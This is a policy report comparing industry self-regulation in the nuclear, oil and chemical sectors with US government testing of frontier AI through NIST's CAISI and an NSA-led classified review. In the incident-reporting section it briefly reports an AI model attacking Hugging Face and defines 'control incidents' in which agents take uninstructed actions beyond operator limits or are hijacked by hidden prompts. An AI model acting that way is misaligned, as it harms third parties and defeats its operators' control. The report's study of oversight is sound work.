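The company's president resigned on 3 February and its chairman retired in April, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest until then (the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). It did not allow the plant to restart until April 1989. A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million. INPO had been making much the same criticisms since 1984, but the directors probably took them more seriously when each month of delay was costing millions of dollars and they needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

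INPO's secrecy also made it harder for Pennsylvania's governor to judge for himself whether the plant was safe. After months of asking, he ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the state did not reach an agreement on access until February 1989.

### INPO's effect on safety

*Changing Business as Usual* reports that the nuclear industry significantly reduced its annual automatic emergency shutdowns over three decades, but it doesn't give the number before or after. It also reports that the industry cut its collective radiation rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. The commission gave INPO part of the credit.

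More exact counts would not show how large a part INPO played in the improvement, because all the operators belonged to it and there are no outside plants for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, just as INPO began work. Operators had a commercial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns too, since an idle reactor earns nothing and its owner may have to buy electricity elsewhere. INPO, the tighter rules or the commercial incentive could each have produced much of the improvement. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, judged it highly successful. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of its inspections as lacking rigour and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The evidence supports little more than the commission's conclusion that INPO "does appear to have helped".

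### The American Petroleum Institute

The blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 men in April 2010 and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote safety standards for offshore drilling, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. It had great technical expertise, and the Department of the Interior often turned its documents into formal regulations.

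The commission concluded that API could not be relied on for safety standards while it did both jobs. Industry officials told the commission that API's proposals had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator", meaning something almost every operator could already meet. Any weak standard the department copied became part of the law. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or for the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas are leaking into it, and both mattered at the well that blew out. API had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every company to show it had a complete system for managing safety, though many of the same companies already worked under such a system in the North Sea.

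From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation, which is plausible because many companies operated in both places. The comparison cannot establish how much of the gap API caused. The case against API rests more on what it lobbied against and on what its own industry said about its standards. API rejected the commission's criticism of the industry, and one of its directors called that criticism a great disservice to the industry's workers, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

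The commission recommended an independent safety authority in government, supplemented by an industry safety institute modeled on INPO and entirely separate from API. The institute would need the backing of chief executives. Its own staff and people on loan from the companies would audit members, who might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government controls drilling rights on the outer continental shelf, so it could make membership a condition of access. The commission still suggested one of API's 1993 documents on safety management as a reasonable starting point. A lobby group's draft can be useful if a separate body decides whether it is strict enough.

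Some parts of INPO would have been hard to copy. Reactors stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while rigs move and drilling methods vary. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that there can be more than one right way to drill a well, which makes it harder for an inspector to mark someone down. Companies also worried about antitrust law and about showing their technology to competitors.

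The industry's quickest response was equipment to contain the next spill. In July 2010 four of the five largest companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to a system that could capture up to 100,000 barrels a day from a leaking well. The commission welcomed it but worried that its funding would decline. The companies had made similar promises after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 and then forgotten them. In 2011 the industry opened the Center for Offshore Safety, which aims to prevent accidents by promoting audits of companies' safety systems. The centre is part of API, an arrangement the commission had advised against.

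### Responsible Care and its members' emissions

Chemical makers offer better evidence than nuclear operators or oil companies, because many firms stayed outside the industry's scheme and researchers could compare members with non-members. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the whole chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, made the scheme, called Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

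The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a firm to have a plan for reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Firms assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time of the first large study of the programme.

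That study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox weighted the 246 chemicals that were on the list throughout by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by the gap between this estimate and its actual emissions.

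Firms with poor scores were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Dirty firms had more to gain from joining because membership made them look like the others, and the association did not keep them out. After 1990, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. In a separate analysis of total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have directed public pressure at non-members.

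The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the members' slower improvement in scores was no longer statistically significant. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions across the industry nearly halved over the decade, so many members were getting cleaner, but no faster than non-members.

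Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a statistical method intended to correct for the kind of firm that chooses to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of reductions.

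The same economists also studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and the results were more favourable: membership appeared to reduce accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). The two findings may both be right, because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and may bring a lawsuit, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A firm therefore has more reason to follow the safety code than the pollution code.

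The association responded to criticism by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme that outsiders had to verify, it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). It later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, though such certification does not necessarily involve checking emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found, in an early version of their work, that emissions at members' plants did not start to fall any faster after certification began.

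### Five conditions

The three cases suggest five conditions for industry self-regulation.

| Condition | INPO | API | Responsible Care, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through reputation |
| Few members | 26 utilities | Large and varied industry | 130 to 160 firms |
| A regulator behind the private body | Yes, with power to close a plant | Yes, but it relied on API for its own rules | Pollution law, but nobody outside enforced the codes |
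| Sanctions | Grades before peers, insurance costs | No system of graded inspections | Expulsion, never used |
| Separation from lobbying | Yes | No | No |

INPO met all five conditions, and each of the other two bodies lacked several, so these cases alone cannot show which condition matters most. The commission's report also describes a voluntary programme under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. There were few banks and one failure could hurt them all, but the programme failed to prevent disaster at Bear Stearns, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended it, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Having few members and a shared danger was evidently not enough. King later reached a similar view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, arguing that successful programmes use pressure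 from government or campaigners to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

There are few frontier developers in 2026, which makes it easier for them to agree on a test and to notice if one of them is cheating. As with the DNA suppliers, their small number does not help with developers that stay out of the agreement.

The developers only partly share the risk of an accident. If criminals used one company's model to cause a catastrophe, governments might restrict all of them, much as Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. But a smaller failure could help a company's rivals. Regulation limited competition among the utilities, whereas a business that loses confidence in one AI model can often buy another. A chief executive who hears that a competitor got a 4 may therefore be more likely to tell customers than to offer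 help.

Competition also makes INPO's inspections hard to imitate. A utility gives away little when an engineer from another utility spends two weeks in its control room, but an OpenAI researcher could learn things worth a great deal of money from two weeks with an unreleased Anthropic model. A body for AI developers would probably need to rely on permanent staff and independent experts and, as INPO does, pay them well enough to compete with the companies.

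AI developers lack a comparable regulator, which is the largest gap. No American agency licenses frontier models, so none can do to a developer what the NRC did to Peach Bottom. The European Commission has legal powers over models sold in the European Union, but a private body set up by American developers at home would have no comparable authority behind it. Developers also have no mutual insurer that requires them to join such a body. Large buyers, especially governments, could supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to buy models from developers that stay out or fail to fix what inspectors find.

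Separation from lobbying is the one condition the developers could meet by themselves. They would have to write it into the rules of whichever body they use, whether the Frontier Model Forum or the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Each company would still lobby for itself, but the body that tested its models would take no part.

Any such body would also need a common measure, which frontier developers lack. King and Lenox could test the chemical makers' claims only because the law required plants inside and outside the programme to report the same chemicals in the same units. Without one, an outsider could not yet repeat that study for AI. Until developers agree on at least a common test, a grade from 1 to 5 would mostly reflect the inspectors' own judgment.

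## NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is the American agency whose everyday work comes closest to writing a common test. Its laboratories have kept the country's reference measurements since 1901, and they also test software. For more than two decades, NIST has invited makers of face-recognition programs to submit them for testing. It runs the programs on photographs the makers have never seen and publishes the error rates. Anyone testing dual-use capabilities would similarly have to keep the test material from developers.

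NIST is not a regulator, so it can't license a product, fine a company or demand to see a model. The Secretary of Commerce can make some of NIST's computer-security standards binding on federal agencies, but a private company has to follow a NIST document only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. Under the new federal policy on synthetic DNA, for example, NIST tests the screening software and the agencies that fund research impose the penalty.

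### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to produce, within a year, a voluntary framework for protecting power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure from cyber attack. NIST first asked the public what companies already did to protect themselves. It then held five workshops around the country, where engineers and managers from those companies worked through successive outlines. It released a preliminary version for comment in October and published the Cybersecurity Framework on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

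NIST could move this fast partly because the framework requires so little of companies. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divides these into 98 desired outcomes, each with references to standards that already existed. Each company assesses its own progress and sets its own target, so there was no pass mark to fight over. The same method would probably work for a shared set of terms and might work for test methods. Thresholds are harder because they are meant to single out some models, whose developers will then have to do something expensive.

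Use of the framework grew quickly, though nobody knows exactly how much. The research firm Gartner estimated that about 30% of American organisations used it by 2015. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had measured how widely companies in their sectors had adopted it. The framework also sets no minimum, so an organisation that uses it may have done very little.

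Governments and large buyers, rather than NIST itself, later gave the Cybersecurity Framework some force. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it to manage their own security. In 2018 Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defence in data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes conform to the framework or to one of several alternatives. Many large buyers now ask about it in their contracts with suppliers. The companies at NIST's workshops might have argued harder over the text if they had known that courts would read it.

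NIST wrote the first edition of its Cybersecurity Framework in a year but revised it only in 2018 and 2024. If it revised a test of AI models that slowly, the test would be too outdated to be useful for most of the time between revisions.

### The draft on misuse risk

NIST's work on frontier models began in 2023, when the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including universities, advocacy groups and the largest developers. Its membership was far broader than that of any developers' association, and many members had never trained or tested a frontier model.

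The institute's most relevant document for capability standards is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published as a draft in July 2024. The draft gave developers seven objectives, from predicting how someone might misuse a model to publishing their findings. It was voluntary and let developers choose their own thresholds.

Frontier Model Forum (2024), the developers' association, supported most of the draft in its formal comment but asked for changes on four points. Its most important request was that NIST explicitly adopt marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what someone could already do with other tools. In the draft, NIST told developers to compare their model with the alternatives available to an attacker, including other AI models.

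The Forum had a good argument for judging models by marginal risk, since a model that repeats dangerous information already available through a search engine changes little. But the result depends on the baseline used for comparison. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of making a weapon by three percentage points over the previous model, no single increase looks alarming, but the fifth model leaves that chance 15 points higher than it was before the first. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both have one, and a standard based on marginal risk would need one too.

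The Forum also objected to the draft's advice that developers describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. It replied to NIST that such detail could help attackers and could leak into training data, and proposed showing outsiders some of the test prompts while hiding the rest. This is sensible for biology, but a developer that chooses which prompts to hide also limits what outsiders can criticise. NIST could hold the hidden prompts itself, as it does with the photographs in its face-recognition tests.

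The Forum's other two requests were more technical. It asked NIST to specify what kind of outside experts developers should consult and, for biology, suggested virologists and others with laboratory experience. It also asked for a clearer distinction between a model and the finished system built around it, since the system may have filters that the model alone lacks.

NIST issued a second draft in January 2025 that added material on evaluation methods and on cyber, chemical and biological risks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, which gave developers much of what they had asked for on their main point. Within days, President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had commissioned the work. NIST had not issued a final version when its AI Safety Institute changed its name that June.

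### Three names in three years

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre should concentrate on standards because NIST was good at them. But its evaluators continued to test models, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to make the centre permanent, said it had kept many of the same functions under both administrations.

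By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Obernolte's bill, as the House Science Committee approved it, would give it a fourth. New names do little harm in themselves, but a company deciding whether to send its engineers to a two-year drafting effort may reasonably wonder whether the center will still want the result.

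### Testing under agreement

CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably the two from 2024, to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. All the agreements are voluntary.

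CAISI tests models before and after release and does joint research with their developers. Companies often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a lot for a small office, but the count doesn't measure how long each evaluation ran or how hard the testers tried.

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dates from November 2024 and brings together specialists from across the government, including the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. Its members can take part in CAISI's evaluations and comment on them. A computer scientist at NIST may not know which step in making a nerve agent is hardest, but someone at a national laboratory probably does, and may not be free to tell the developer. The agreements therefore allow testing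 in classified settings, which an executive order of June 2026 has since made more important.

NIST has lost trust before by working with security agencies. In September 2013, during the Cybersecurity Framework workshops, newspapers reported, based on leaked documents, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had apparently planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. NIST told users to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Companies kept coming to the workshops, but foreign governments might be less forgiving if they suspected that American intelligence agencies had shaped a test of their own companies' models.

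### What the centre has published

Most of what CAISI learns under these agreements stays with the developer and the government. When the May agreements came out, Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the agreements from its website that month without explanation.

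The centre used to publish some results, including a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. By August members of Congress were asking why. The article also points out that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed private, and outsiders can't tell which.

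A finding of this kind can still help, since the developer can fix a weak safeguard before release. But a hospital choosing between two models learns nothing from it, and a developer outside the agreements can't run the same test on its own model.

CAISI has published more about method than about results. In January 2026 it released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmark tests on language models. The guide is useful groundwork, but it covers testing in general and sets no levels for dual-use capabilities. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST announced a separate platform in July, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If "exclusive" means that developers can't see the data in advance, the platform closely resembles the face-recognition programme and could become the public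 half of capability testing.

The best evidence that the centre can still write shared rules is a set of ten voluntary practices on incidents, from preparation to reporting, for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published them on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a hidden prompt, the agent's actions count as instructed, so those actions are not the main cause of a control incident.

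A reporting scheme needs definitions this careful. The three agencies also produced the document within three months of OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, far less time than the Cybersecurity Framework took. But the definition largely excludes dual-use capabilities. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank and it succeeds, the attack falls outside the definition because the model was following instructions. The document also provides no way to describe how capable that model was.

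Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, says there is no standard process for testing whether AI agents act safely, even in simple cases such as booking a flight. Most tests check whether the agent booked the right flight and miss any serious mistake it made along the way, he says in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación. So the 40 evaluations have not yet led to a published standard for dual-use capabilities. CAISI probably has the material for one, since running that many tests requires settling on budgets, numbers of attempts and pass marks, at least informally.

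### Why CAISI might lead

CAISI can run the same test on unreleased models from several competing developers, which none of those developers can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a test is fair, CAISI can check by running it on both companies' models. It also doesn't sell models, so it gains nothing if a developer's model does badly.

Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in the government, and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. People with that background would have a fair chance of noticing if a company proposed an easy version of a cyber test. They can also consult people with secret knowledge of weapons through TRAINS. By contrast, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that private testing firms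 lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

The other argument for CAISI is that its parent agency, NIST, has already persuaded large, competing companies to agree on a common document, the Cybersecurity Framework. It did so within a year and in public, with drafts that anyone could criticise. NIST's inability to punish the companies may even have helped, because they could speak freely to it about their weaknesses.

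### Influence, leadership and money

Neither developers nor other parts of the federal government have to act on CAISI's findings. In 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, those evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders.

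The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

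The White House has meanwhile become more involved with the centre, according to two accounts that rely on unnamed sources. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director (relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

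Some people think the move could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry or the president. The critics may be too gloomy about ordinary testing, since an evaluator close to the White House is more likely to be heard. But the move is plainly bad for a convener, because companies that think the president favours a rival will distrust its tests, and the treatment of Burns gave Anthropic, at least, some reason to do so. CAISI does well on independence from the companies it binds, which is one of the six tests for a convener, but it has little independence from the administration in power.

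CAISI's budget is also small. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total to about $15 million a year. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that total and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million and puts the American budget at an eighth of the British one. The two comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

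INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, had a 2010 budget about ten times the centre's appropriation, and it dealt with reactors whose designs had hardly changed in decades. Kratsios told Congress that specialists in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector, and he favours short tours of duty in government. Such tours would help the centre run tests but are less suited to maintaining a standard, which needs people who remember the reasons behind the last edition.

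### Bills to make the centre permanent

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never authorised it. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also block many state laws on how companies develop AI models.

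The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The one on CAISI, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. It would authorise only $20 million a year, through 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and then withdrew a change to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

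None of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At that point, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation, with $100 million a year for the centre, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If they fail, the bill lapses and its supporters have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Trahan may pursue a related bill on frontier model safety without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Senate bill from February with bipartisan sponsors would also put the centre into law, so the idea could survive the change of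 majority.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It wouldn't stop a president from removing its director after four days unless Congress protected the post. It also wouldn't oblige developers to hand over their models, since the guidelines and standards in Obernolte's bills are voluntary. The House bill calls for a study of whether the centre should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some members have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and weapons expertise and does not have the Commerce Department's duty to promote business. A move might bring more classified knowledge and more money, but the centre would lose NIST's reputation as a neutral host.

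Two bills from the autumn would give NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, very different roles. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST bring AI companies together with the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks to write voluntary standards for using AI in defence (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). NIST used the same method for the Cybersecurity Framework, and it would let the likely victims of an attack help write the standards. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require powerful models to be reviewed before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but developers would have to give their models to the NSA for testing (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

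## Security agencies and the White House

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a key role in the government's voluntary scheme for testing AI models. In May 2026 spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over which of them should do the testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump largely settled the dispute in the spy agencies' favour by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

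### The text of the order

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models under its own agreements with developers. The benchmark also does not cover biology or chemistry, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

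The NSA director has the final say, though the order is unclear about what the director decides. It assigns the director "such a determination" right after a sentence on determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the phrase to include the decision on each model, which is probably what the drafters meant. The director must first consult the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. This second list does not include NIST's director.

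Developers can't decline the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn’t voluntary at all." But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so an unwanted label would most likely come after release, too late for early access.

Handing over the model is voluntary. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That is a limited release to selected organisations, and the order sets no date for any public release that might follow. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would comply. The order doesn't set out what happens if the agencies dislike what they find, and it rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. According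 to a legal analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before attackers can, much as O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. It has no criteria for choosing among them, even though a bank that gets a powerful flaw-finding model a month before its competitors has an advantage.

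### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. An official told Axios that unclassified documents need not go to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios reported on 9 September that officials had shown the final version to a larger group of companies on 4 August but had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so those present have to rely on memory (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

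Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through unnamed people at the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks", and one source summarised the government's position as "you know what I mean".

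If these accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the order's, which relies on a fixed level of cyber capability. "State of the art" is relative, so a model could be dangerous enough to meet the order's threshold and still fall outside the framework because a rival's model was better. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers can't recall the weights once they are released, which is a good reason to test the models before release. The exclusion spares smaller American developers some trouble, but Nolan found that some of them dislike it because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

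The framework reportedly restricts the company's own employees from using the model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who has access. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they disrupt the work of a company that uses its unreleased models to write code and do research, and they give it a reason to submit a model late or for only a few days. Officials have in any case asked for models as close to release as possible. By then the developer has announced plans and booked computing power, so a serious finding is hardest to act on.

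In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the sequence of events. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. News that the administration had approved a broad launch came on 8 July. The Center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, also calls the system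 "de facto licensing".

Both episodes predate the finished framework, so they are evidence of what the administration is willing to do, not of how the reviews work. They do suggest that the security agencies and the White House have a means of getting developers to comply, which NIST lacks. The administration also wrote the framework in two months, compared with a year for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, partly because it consulted so few people.

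### The NSA as setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no independent expert can notice the fault. For example, a test might give models too few attempts or contain tasks that fail because of a bug in the testing software, and the same office would then rely on the scores.

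The Federation proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards, though cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation's candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

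These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers. But their funding comes from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Although they could catch an honest mistake in the benchmark, they are less well placed to tell their sponsor that it has set the threshold in the wrong place or for the wrong reasons. An assessor with a different funder, such as CAISI or one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would be a stronger check.

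There are good arguments against the Federation's position. The NSA knows which software flaws foreign governments are already exploiting and how skilled their hackers are, so it can judge whether a model's new exploit would give them anything they lack. Developers and most of NIST can't judge that. Some of the best test material may be unpatched flaws, which would help attackers if published. Keeping test tasks secret also keeps them out of training data.

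That argument supports giving the NSA a large part in writing and running the tests. It gives less support to leaving the final decision to the agency's director, because deciding how much risk the public should bear takes more than knowledge of foreign hackers. The NSA would also benefit from a model that finds unrepaired flaws, since it often uses such flaws to break into foreign networks. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

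### Dual_EC_DRBG

The random-number generator that NIST withdrew after the 2013 leaks is a precedent for trusting the NSA's word where few outsiders can check it. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others and had a slight statistical bias that cryptographers had already pointed out.

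The method used two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it used Q to compute an output and P to compute its next secret state. The two points are related by a hidden number that is practically impossible to calculate from them, but someone who chose the points could have picked that number first. With it, an eavesdropper could take a single output of about 30 bytes, try the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits left out of the output, recover the next secret state, and predict every "random" number after that. The NSA had supplied the points, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

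Two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the problem in August 2007. They did not claim that anyone had planted the weakness, and no one has since shown publicly that the NSA holds the number. NIST left the method in the standard for nearly eight more years. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

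After the newspaper reports of September 2013, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the method from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. Later that year Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewalls. Outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with their own, which let them use a weakness that may have been meant for one agency.

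NIST's outside advisory board asked seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review what had gone wrong. In July 2014 the board recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Several of the experts thought NIST had deferred to the NSA too readily despite known warnings. In revised procedures finalized in 2016, NIST committed to seeking public comment, recording how it makes decisions, and acknowledging NSA staff who contribute to a document. NIST kept its ties with the NSA, which federal law still requires it to consult and whose mathematicians are very good.

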